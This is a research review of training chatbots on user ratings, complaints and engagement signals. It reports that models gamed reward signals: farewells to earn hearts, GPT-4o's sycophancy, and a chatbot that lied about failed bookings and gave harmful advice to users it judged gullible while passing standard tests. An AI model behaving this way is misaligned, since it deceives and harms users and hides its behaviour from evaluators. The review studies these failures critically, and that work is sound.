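In 2023, Xu and colleagues compared the last two uses when they trained BlenderBot 3x. The models are long out of date, so the results can't be taken as a forecast for current ones.

The researchers first trained reward models to predict whether a message was good or bad. One was trained on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from users, and another on 22,928 messages labelled by crowdworkers. They tested each model on messages that three crowdworkers all agreed about, and on a standard set of safe and unsafe messages.

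| Training labels | Accuracy, good or bad | Accuracy, safe or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| User reactions | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| User reactions after filtering | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Crowdworker labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Crowdworker labels and filtered reactions | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Crowdworker labels, reactions and safety datasets | 87.5% | 98.2% |

Filtering out unreliable users added 1.3 percentage points. Adding the filtered reactions to the crowdworker labels gained only 0.4 points and lowered the safety test score by 2.8 points.

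User reactions helped mainly when crowdworker labels were scarce. A reward model trained on about 1,900 crowdworker labels scored 82.5%, better than one trained on user reactions alone, and adding the reactions raised the score to 83.8%. With about 7,700 labels, adding the reactions made no difference. A developer who can afford a few thousand careful labels may therefore gain little from adding a much larger number of user reactions.

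The comparison favours the crowdworkers, however, because crowdworkers also supplied the labels that counted as correct. If users disliked a message for a reason that outsiders couldn't see, a reward model that learned to predict their dislike would score as less accurate. The test also left out messages on which the crowdworkers disagreed, so it doesn't show how well either source handles matters of taste.

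Next, Xu and colleagues trained several versions of a small, 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3. Training raised the probability of each word in good messages. For bad messages, they used Cringe loss, which makes each word less likely relative to another word to which the model also gave a high probability. They measured the share of new responses that their reward model classified as good, and how many words those responses shared with answers written by members of the laboratory.

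| Data added to training | Reward model's score | Overlap with expert answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| Everything users wrote | 79.0% | 15.3 |
| Everything the chatbot wrote | 84.2% | 16.6 |
| Users' ratings, used directly | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Labels from a reward model trained on users' ratings | 89.5% | 16.8 |
| Labels from a reward model with crowdworker and safety data too | 90.4% | 17.5 |
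| The same, with a second round of training | 94.5% | 17.8 |

Training the chatbot to imitate users made it worse, which is unsurprising because many of them were trying to provoke it. Training directly on their ratings raised the score by 1.8 points but lowered the overlap with expert answers. The ratings helped more when they were first used to train a reward model. Users had rated fewer than one in twenty of the chatbot's messages, but the reward model could label all of them and smooth over some individual rating mistakes.

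These scores should be treated with caution because they came from the developers' own reward model. In the last two rows, that model also labelled the training data, so the chatbot was trained to produce replies that the model would score highly. In the row for users' ratings alone, a different reward model labelled the data, but the scoring model had been trained partly on the same ratings. Overlap with expert answers is a more independent measure, but a crude one, since a good reply can use entirely different words. By that measure, the reward model built from users' ratings improved the chatbot only from 16.5 to 16.8.

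For the final test, Xu and colleagues trained a 175-billion-parameter version in three rounds and asked crowdworkers to judge its responses in 213 real conversations. The crowdworkers rated 85.3% of the old model's responses as good, compared with 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% of the new model's after successive rounds. Public users also seemed to prefer the new model. They liked 3.47% of its messages, compared with 2.12% of the old one's, and disliked 1.40%, compared with 1.63%. However, they marked slightly more of its messages as nonsensical or repetitive, although these figures are small.

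The human evaluation is good evidence that BlenderBot 3x was better than BlenderBot 3, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from users' ratings. The researchers also trained the final version's reward model on crowdworker labels and safety datasets. After the first round, they added handmade rules to catch repeated phrases and missing punctuation, and dropped liked messages from users whose conversations contained unsafe messages. Nobody trained a full-size version with all of this but without the users' ratings.

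A higher score for general quality didn't make the model safer either. When the small model continued the most hostile conversations, its share of safe responses fell from 64.2% to 59.8% after training with the full reward model. The researchers then used separate examples to train the model to politely decline to discuss sensitive subjects, but not to give that reply in harmless conversations. Safe responses rose to 99.6%, and the reward model's score stayed at 90.4%.

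### Turning written complaints into training data

BlenderBot 3x learned from users' clicks on feedback buttons, but users' written replies contain more information. A developer can see what went wrong from a reply like "No, I said Tuesday," but not from a thumbs-down. Such replies are hard to find among ordinary requests.

Two early attempts used different collections of conversations. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) searched LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations from the site now called Arena. They defined five types of feedback, four negative and one positive, and labelled a sample by hand. After they removed offensive and non-English conversations, the sample had 223 conversations containing 101 pieces of feedback.

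| Type | Example | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error only | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praise | "Thank you!" | 9 |

About a third of these conversations contained feedback. To find it automatically, Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave a language model, Mixtral, the five definitions and asked it to copy out any matching text and name its type. A program then discarded anything the user hadn't written. On the hand-labelled sample, 58 of the 134 passages the method returned were real feedback, a precision of 43%. The method found 58% of the real feedback in the sample, which is its recall.

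The method extracted 173,859 examples from the full collection. If its precision was the same there, about 99,000 of them were not feedback by the researchers' standard. Some of these mistakes were debatable. After a chatbot explained how it worked, one user asked "Can I make you on my own computer?", which Mixtral classified as a request for clarification and the researchers classified as a new question. Current models would probably do better, but a developer should still measure precision by hand before training on the results.

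Don-Yehiya and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate 8,448 answers that users had apparently praised. Its answers beat the original model's in 78% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. Training on the same number of randomly chosen chats gave a win rate of 75%, so most of the improvement came from training on chatbot conversations at all, and selecting praised answers added only three percentage points. A further round of training that also used negative feedback raised the win rate to 79%.

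Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, turned complaints into pairs of answers. They used WildChat, a collection of conversations by people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing what they wrote. Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-4 checks each message from a user against nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction, such as thanking the chatbot or asking for a revision.
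2. GPT-4 summarises what the user wanted, for example "concise and direct answers".
3. The answer that prompted the complaint becomes the worse half of the pair.
4. GPT-4 answers the same request again, with the summary as an instruction and an order to keep the answer safe. This becomes the better half.

The result was 20,281 pairs. In another version, the model in training wrote both answers itself, one with the summary and one without.

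GPT-4's labels agreed moderately with those of human experts, about as well as the experts agreed with one another. But the method doesn't check whether users prefer the new answer. The user supplies only the complaint, and GPT-4 infers what would have satisfied that person and writes it, so its own tendencies also enter the training data.

Shi and colleagues compared models trained on these pairs with models trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had chosen the better answers without any user feedback. For the small model Phi 3, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test that uses an AI judge and corrects for length, rose from 24.3% to 34.9% with WildFeedback and to 32.5% with UltraFeedback. So users' complaints can account for at most a few points of a ten-point gain. Even this difference might come from the prompts, since WildFeedback uses longer conversations with real users. When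 GPT-4 wrote the answers, Qwen 2 scored slightly lower with WildFeedback (39.4%) than with UltraFeedback (40.6%).

### Whether the content of complaints helps

Researchers still disagree about whether what users write is worth training on, and specifically whether training on a complaint improves a model more than training on guidance from a stronger model that hasn't read the complaint.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested this on the LMSYS and WildChat conversations. They took answers that users had complained about and used GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the conversations, to write new ones. They gave it only the user's request in one version, and added the old answer and the complaint in the other. They trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations of each kind and tested them on the short questions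 of MT-Bench and on 500 longer and harder requests from WildBench. GPT-4 graded the answers.

| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, complaint unseen | MT-Bench, complaint used | WildBench, complaint unseen | WildBench, complaint used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
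| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped on MT-Bench in three of four cases and hurt on WildBench in all four. On WildBench, both Vicuna models trained with complaints scored below the original Vicuna's 26.0.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the two tests reward different behavior. A complaint often reveals something the user wanted but hadn't mentioned. Training on the revised answer teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which may help with a short, vague question. WildBench requests usually spell out what the user wants, so guessing may lead the model away from its instructions.

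Complaints weren't a reliable way to select examples either. When GPT-4o-mini saw only the requests, training on requests that had drawn complaints beat training on random ones in two of four cases on MT-Bench and in none on WildBench. Most of the WildBench differences were tiny, though.

The researchers also tried the most direct use of the feedback, training models to make praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely. On WildBench, Vicuna fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS feedback and to 24.3 with WildChat feedback, while Mistral, which started much lower, generally improved. Praise was a particular problem on LMSYS, where users often gave it after tricking a model into doing something harmful, and the prompts that led to it were of lower quality than random ones. On WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were of higher quality than random ones, so training on praise may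 help in one product and do harm in another.

### The case that AI judges miss the benefit

In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend replied in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the feedback is useful but the usual tests don't show its value. They asked a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, to revise faulty answers with and without seeing the user's complaint. Another AI model then checked whether each revision addressed the complaint.

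For their controlled test, the researchers took 500 difficult requests, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, along with good answers from OpenAI's o3 model. They damaged each answer in four ways, such as replacing the name of a programming library or reversing cause and effect, and wrote a short complaint about each fault. For the test on real feedback, they used 1,000 complaints from people's conversations with chatbots.

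| Share of faults fixed | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, damaged answers | 86% | 96% |
| Small model, damaged answers | 49% | 81% |
| Large model, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Small model, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had a stronger AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare each pair of revisions without seeing the complaint. On real complaints, it preferred the revision made without the complaint in 55% of cases for the large model and 52% for the small one. When only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the fault, the judge chose that revision in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one.

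They offer two reasons. Without a complaint to guide it, a model tends to polish tone and layout, which the judge scores highly. The judge also tends to miss the faults that a similar model can't fix without help. If this is right, anyone who uses an AI judge to measure the value of feedback will underestimate it most where the model most needs help.

Shi and colleagues had similarly found that, without a checklist of what each user had wanted, GPT-4 often failed to prefer the answers written to satisfy users. But each checklist came from the same complaint that had guided the answer, so it favoured that answer.

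The first of the reply's three weaknesses is that its figures for real complaints come from a selected group. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an AI model to filter the complaints, keeping only those that would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question if acted on. The filter kept only 47.9% and rejected the rest as matters of taste or individual circumstance. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan has a fair complaint, but a model shouldn't be trained to give a vegan dish to everyone who asks for pasta. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of the filter's decisions.

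Liu and colleagues didn't separate these two kinds of complaint, which may explain part of the dispute. If about half of the complaints in their data applied only to the person who wrote them, training on all of them would have taught the model many wishes that other users don't share. The findings that unsorted complaints are poor training data and that the general ones are useful could then both be true.

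The second weakness is the automatic check. Its results agreed well with human annotators' judgments on damaged answers, where the researchers knew the right correction (a kappa of 0.81 out of 1), but much less well on real complaints (0.24). The rise from 70% to 89% therefore rests on a check whose results often differ from people's judgments of what counts as a fix.

The check also favours revisions made with the complaint, because it measures whether a revision did what the complaint requested, and only one of the two models had read the complaint. If a chatbot correctly says a meeting is on Tuesday and the user insists it is on Thursday, a revision that changes the day to Thursday satisfies the complaint but makes the answer wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that the check is only an approximation for real complaints.

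Some of the "unfixed" answers that the AI judge preferred may therefore have been better. The results for damaged answers are more trustworthy. When only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the damage, the judge preferred that revision in 55% of cases for the large model and 81% for the small one. So AI judges miss real corrections, though probably less often than the 34% figure suggests.

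The third weakness is that nobody trained a model. The model was given the complaint while it revised the answer, but training has to change how it answers other people's requests, when no complaint is available. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold for training, but earlier results from Liu and colleagues show that a revision can respond to a complaint and still be bad training data.

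In the controlled test, the small model also fixed more damaged answers when the feedback was more detailed. It fixed 49% with no feedback, about 60% when told only that the answer was wrong, 66% when told what the problem was, and 81% when told how to fix it. Every complaint in this test was true, but a real thumbs-down is less dependable, as the BlenderBot 3 audit found.

### Training on users' conversations

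In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) at Meta compared two ways of training a small Llama model on WildChat conversations in which users had asked for changes. In one, the model rewrote its answers after reading the users' feedback, and in the other, it wrote new answers without reading the feedback. Both times, the model then learned to prefer the new answers to the old ones.

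For later conversations by 100 WildChat users, an AI judge estimated whether each user would prefer a model's response or ChatGPT's original one. The untrained model won 32.5% of comparisons, the model trained without feedback 46.3%, and the model trained with feedback 52.0%. On AlpacaEval 2, which isn't tailored to individual users, the two trained models scored 34.7% and 35.2%, respectively. Using the feedback therefore helped noticeably with users like those in the training data, but hardly at all on general questions.

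Most of the gain also depended on filtering. The rewrites were based on users' messages, but Jin and colleagues used a reward model trained on other data to drop those that scored below the original answer. They also dropped other low-quality examples. Training on users' feedback improved the two sets of results by 23.4 and 17.7 points with these filters, but by only 2.5 and 3.3 points without them.

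Ten people also judged 50 responses each and preferred the trained model to the untrained one 72.6% of the time. This supports the AI judge's verdict that training helped. But they didn't compare the trained model with the version trained without feedback, so their votes don't measure what the feedback added.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether it matters how many people the data come from. They trained one model on conversations with 1,268 users and another on the same amount of data from 10 heavy users. The model trained on data from more users did better, which is a practical reason to limit how much each person contributes.

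Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, dispensed with both rewrites and reward models. Their method asks how the model's original answer would have looked to it if it had known what the user would write next. For each word or part of a word in the answer, it calculates

A = ln(probability with the user's next message) − ln(probability without it)

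Training makes the word more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a model gives "Hey" a probability of 30% as the first word of an email and uses it, and the user replies, "Rewrite in a formal, professional tone." If the model gives "Hey" a probability of 3% when it can see that reply, A is ln(0.03/0.30), or −2.3, and training makes "Hey" less likely in similar emails. If the user instead changes the subject and asks for 27 × 4, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing. Many irrelevant messages therefore have little effect on training, without anyone having to label them.

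The researchers trained the open model Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, and separately on the same number of randomly chosen WildChat conversations. The last two tests in the table, IFEval and MMLU-Pro, don't use an AI judge. IFEval uses a program to check whether a model followed instructions such as a word limit, and MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions.

| Test | Before training | Conversations with feedback | Random conversations |
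|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Arena-Hard, difficult prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small but appear on all five tests when the conversations contain feedback. They are weaker with random conversations, and the score on difficult prompts falls slightly. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost about 1 point on difficult prompts. The method seems to work best when the model is already good at interpreting what users mean.

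These results show that ordinary follow-up messages can slightly improve a fairly modern model, even on measures that don't rely on an AI judge. They also show that such data can help somewhat without a separate reward model. This contrasts with the findings of Jin and colleagues, but the two methods are too different to compare directly. The conversations came from older versions of ChatGPT, so the model learned from complaints about another model's answers. It might learn more from complaints about its own answers.

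The method cannot distinguish a reasonable request from a hostile one. If a user replies to a refusal with "stop lecturing me and answer", training may make the words of the refusal less likely, whether the request was harmless or dangerous. In tests with simulated users, Qwen3-4B adapted quickly to one person's preferred style, beating its original version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that people could use the same mechanism to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. They suggest giving the model written principles for interpreting users' messages, but they did not test this.

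## When training for approval makes a model worse

The experiments with ratings and written complaints mostly used modest amounts of training. If a developer trains a model harder on an imperfect score, the result can be what researchers call overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse.

### Why high scores overstate quality

Suppose a reward model's score for a response is the response's true quality plus an error:

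score = quality + error

Suppose also that quality and error vary independently from one response to the next, and that both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. If a developer generates several responses and picks the one with the highest score, the expected share of the apparent gain that is real is

real gain / apparent gain = σ²(quality) / (σ²(quality) + σ²(error))

Here σ² is the variance, a measure of spread. A response can score highly because it is good or because the error happens to raise its score, and the top-scoring response usually benefits from both. If quality and error have equal variance, only half of the gain is real.

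For example, if quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 10 responses will score about 2.2 points above average, but its quality will be only about 1.1 points above average. For the highest-scoring of 100, the figures are about 3.5 and 1.8. The score overstates the improvement, but the developer still gets a better response.

Training for approval can make a model worse because a reward model's errors correlate with features of the text, such as a cheerful tone, and the model being trained can learn to produce those features. Training also moves the model towards text unlike anything people rated, so developers penalise it for drifting too far from the starting model.

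Training that fully succeeds multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(score/β), where β is the strength of that penalty, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a trick that adds 3 points to its score but takes 1 point off its quality, and that all responses are otherwise equal.

| Penalty strength β | Responses with the trick | Change in average score | Change in average quality |
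|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | +0.06 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | 29% | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| 0.25 | 99% | +2.98 | −0.99 |

Picking the best of 10 responses from the starting model would produce the trick only 1% of the time. Training with a weak penalty makes the trick the normal response, and the developer sees the score rise by 3 points while quality falls by 1 point.

### Picking the best of many versions

A company can overoptimise without training on any votes, by testing many versions of a model and releasing the one voters like best. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that some companies did this on Arena. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies.

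Researchers submitted two identical copies of one model to see how much luck could raise a score. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference in their scores is ordinary noise. But a company that keeps the higher score still benefits from the noise.

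The two sides also disagree about the size of the benefit. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report a simulated benefit of about 100 points for 10 versions; in another, they report about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena objects that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. It estimates a benefit of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which falls to zero as new votes come in.

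A rough calculation supports LMArena on the effect of luck. With 3,000 votes in evenly matched contests, chance typically moves a score by about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would gain about 14. Even a gain of that size could matter, because Arena scores are so close together.

Collecting new votes removes the effect of luck, but not of a bias that voters share, such as a taste for bold text. In a statement reported by the technology news site The Decoder, LMArena's team said it was a good thing if testing helped companies fit their models to millions of people's preferences. That is true only to the extent that those preferences reflect what makes a model good.

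Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on Arena data makes a model better in general. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Arena. An AI judge compared the models' answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, which consists of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. The models were also tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

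| Training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues describe the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a gain of 112%. LMArena replies that Arena-Hard involves no human votes, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on Arena itself. The evidence for overfitting is also incomplete, because there was little reason to expect chat data to improve a multiple-choice score. However, a company with recent Arena data sees some future prompts in advance. Of the prompts Singh and colleagues received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

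LMArena said it would mark a released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes, if the company had tested more than 10 versions at once.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a response to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained the chatbot to earn more hearts. About one response in 1,000 gets one. The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later.

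Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a response would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the real rate of hearts. But Meta hadn't trained those versions to earn hearts, so the correlation didn't show whether the score would remain accurate once a chatbot was trained to raise it.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The versions had the same rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3), and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

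| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts remained rare, since a 28% rise means about 1,280 per million responses instead of 1,000. The researchers estimated that the 9.7% rise could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. The true range is probably wider, because they treated every prompt as independent even though one user can give many hearts. The helpfulness percentages are hard to interpret because a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero, but helpfulness fell more when hearts had more weight.

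The farewells are a real example of the trick in the table above. People often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" had received hearts twice as often as average. The version with the most weight on hearts learned to end conversations that users hadn't finished. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, then said it again after each further message. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without that reward.

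Their tone also became more cheerful. Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones and gave low scores to some justified refusals. Filtering its training data barely helped with the refusals, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to offset the low scores.

They judged a weight of 0.1 to be a good balance. They also suggested counting predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, instead of adding the two scores. When the scores are added, enough predicted hearts can make up for a low helpfulness score.

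### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, training on user feedback contributed to a sycophancy failure that affected ChatGPT users worldwide. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. An update to GPT-4o added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. The update also changed how the model used memory and added newer data.

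OpenAI's early assessment is that each of these changes had looked beneficial by itself, but several may have combined to cause the failure. It believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem, but it doesn't blame the thumbs ratings alone.

Adding two feedback signals can make training encourage flattery even when adding either one alone would not. Suppose a flattering answer loses 1 point on the main signal but gains 3 points on each of two new signals. If a developer adds one new signal with a weight of 20%, flattery changes the total reward by 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 3 = −0.2, so training still discourages it. If the developer adds both at 20% each, the change is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 3 = +0.6, so training encourages it. Testing each signal separately would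 not reveal the problem.

OpenAI's standard tests of the updated model generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But the company's A/B tests rely on measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the product, and a model that had learned to win approval would probably do well on these.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. The company had to weigh the testers' unease against the good results from users, and it launched the update.

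The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. The model was flattering users, confirming their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night the company changed the model's system prompt, the instructions it receives before every conversation. On Monday the company began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

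Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try certain updates before release.

OpenAI has said less about how it now uses the ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it said that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it didn't explain the change or say whether thumbs ratings still counted as a reward.

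OpenAI also said it cares more about whether users have done what they came for than about how much time they spend on ChatGPT. But it still tracks whether they return each day, week or month, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Returning is an ambiguous sign, because Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic answers also made people more willing to come back.

### Training on signs of engagement

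Developers also treat continued conversation as a sign of approval. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) tested several such signals on 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict how a user would react to a message. The chatbot then wrote 20 possible replies, and the classifier picked the one most likely to get the desired reaction.

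Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the original chatbot's. The margin in the table is the share of comparisons in which they preferred the new reply, minus the share in which they preferred the original. An AI model counted the controversial and unfriendly replies.

| Desired reaction | Margin, in points | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | | 17% | 9% |
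| Any reply | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of at least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% |
| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% |

Selecting messages that people were likely to answer made the chatbot more provocative without making it better liked. Pang and colleagues suggest that it may have antagonised people into replying. Selecting for joy had the opposite effect, though they note that avoiding controversy can also mean avoiding serious subjects. They only selected among replies the existing chatbot had written, so their experiment doesn't show how much training on these signals would have changed the chatbot.

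Meta has since worked with such signals on a much larger scale. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a model that plays characters for users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their stated goal was engagement, and they measured both its breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and its depth (how much people used them when they did).

The researchers trained models to predict several user reactions, including a thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the conversation within 10 minutes. In a small study, these two predictions largely agreed with the project's main reward model, which learned from trained annotators' choices. Nie and colleagues nevertheless found them unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

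- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the model asks a useful clarifying question and give it to the final answer. A reward for thumbs-ups therefore favours long answers over questions.
- Users tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people are saying thank you and good night. Training then rewards flattery and farewells.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between activities such as romantic role-play and making images. A reward model can predict ratings by recognising the activity, without judging the response.
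- A user's mood carries over from earlier messages, so the reward model may respond to that mood instead of the latest reply.

Meta therefore used these predictions only to help rank several responses when selecting training examples. Like picking the best of 10 responses, this limits the damage because the model isn't searching for new ways to raise the score.

Reinforcement learning went wrong in version 12, even though the project was closely monitored. Meta had one reward model for conversations from public users and another for conversations from internal testers. After training, version 12's replies scored higher than the previous version's on the public-user reward model 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On the internal-tester reward model, they scored higher only 43.7% of the time. When Meta released version 12 to a random group of users for a week,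 engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed.

Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model. They set a target of 60% for the reward model's win rate and a limit of 65%, and the next three versions did better. One failure isn't enough to show that 65% is the right limit, even for Meta. They also cite version 12 as a reason to keep predicted user reactions out of reinforcement learning, but don't say how much those predictions contributed to its failure.

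Emoji use had risen sharply in versions 11 and 12. Removing emojis from the reward model's input did not fully solve this. In one experiment, the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the emojis in earlier messages. The researchers also had to remove emojis from the conversations used as prompts.

The project succeeded by its own standard, since seven of the eight versions it released to the public increased engagement. But if a lonely person starts spending every evening with a character, both measures of engagement rise whether or not that person is better off. Version 7 also scored 50.5% on a mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the standard Llama model of the same size. The lower score may be acceptable in a chat character, but it would not have shown up in the engagement figures.

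### When only a few users reward harm

An average improvement can also hide harm to a small group. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this using AI models that played the users and rated a chatbot's answers, because testing on real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical. The chatbot was usually Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the researchers collected conversations and trained the chatbot to write more like the best-rated answers and less like the worst-rated ones.

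| Setting | What users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a therapist | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the fault | To say that the booking had worked, or to discourage the trip |
| Deciding whether to take a risk | Advice that led them to take it and enjoy it | To leave out the dangers |
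| Asking about politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in another family of models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers. The chatbot learned to identify those users from descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on it. It gave them harmful advice and behaved properly with everyone else. This got it the highest ratings, because the other 98% would have disapproved of harmful advice. The effect did not depend on the exact wording of the descriptions.

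Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no change in this chatbot. The prompts in these tests don't contain the hints that trigger the harmful behaviour.

The researchers then tried to prevent the problem. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour did little to help, even when these made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer might have thought the problem was solved. The researchers also used GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but no variant worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and instead tried to talk people out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

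These results are evidence about what safety tests can miss, but they don't show how often real products behave this way. Williams and colleagues picked settings where they expected trouble, made the simulated users reward harm, and acknowledged that the setting about risky choices was unrealistic. Current models and training methods also differ from those of 2024. But the central assumption, that some people reward answers that are bad for them, is plausible, because Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could disempower them.

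### Warning signs and stopping rules

Meta's two reward models gave conflicting ratings of version 12 before it reached users. Developers can look for the same warning by keeping at least one measure of quality out of training, preferably ratings from independent human judges, and checking it regularly. The following invented figures show how often the reward model and the judges rate the model in training above the starting model.

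| Training steps | Reward model | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 57% | 55% |
| 400 | 63% | 59% |
| 600 | 69% | 58% |
| 800 | 76% | 51% |

Here the developer should use the model from step 400. By step 600 the reward model's score has risen by another 6 points with no sign that the answers improved, and by step 800 most of the earlier gain is gone. A sensible rule is to stop training when the score rises but the judges see no improvement, instead of waiting for proof that the model has got worse. With 1,500 comparisons at each step, the judges' figures have a margin of error of about 2.5 points, which is small enough to detect the fall to 51% but too large to distinguish 59% from 58%.

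The version with the best result will also have been a little lucky, for the same reason that the best of 50 models on Arena is. The developer should have that version judged again on new prompts before relying on its result.

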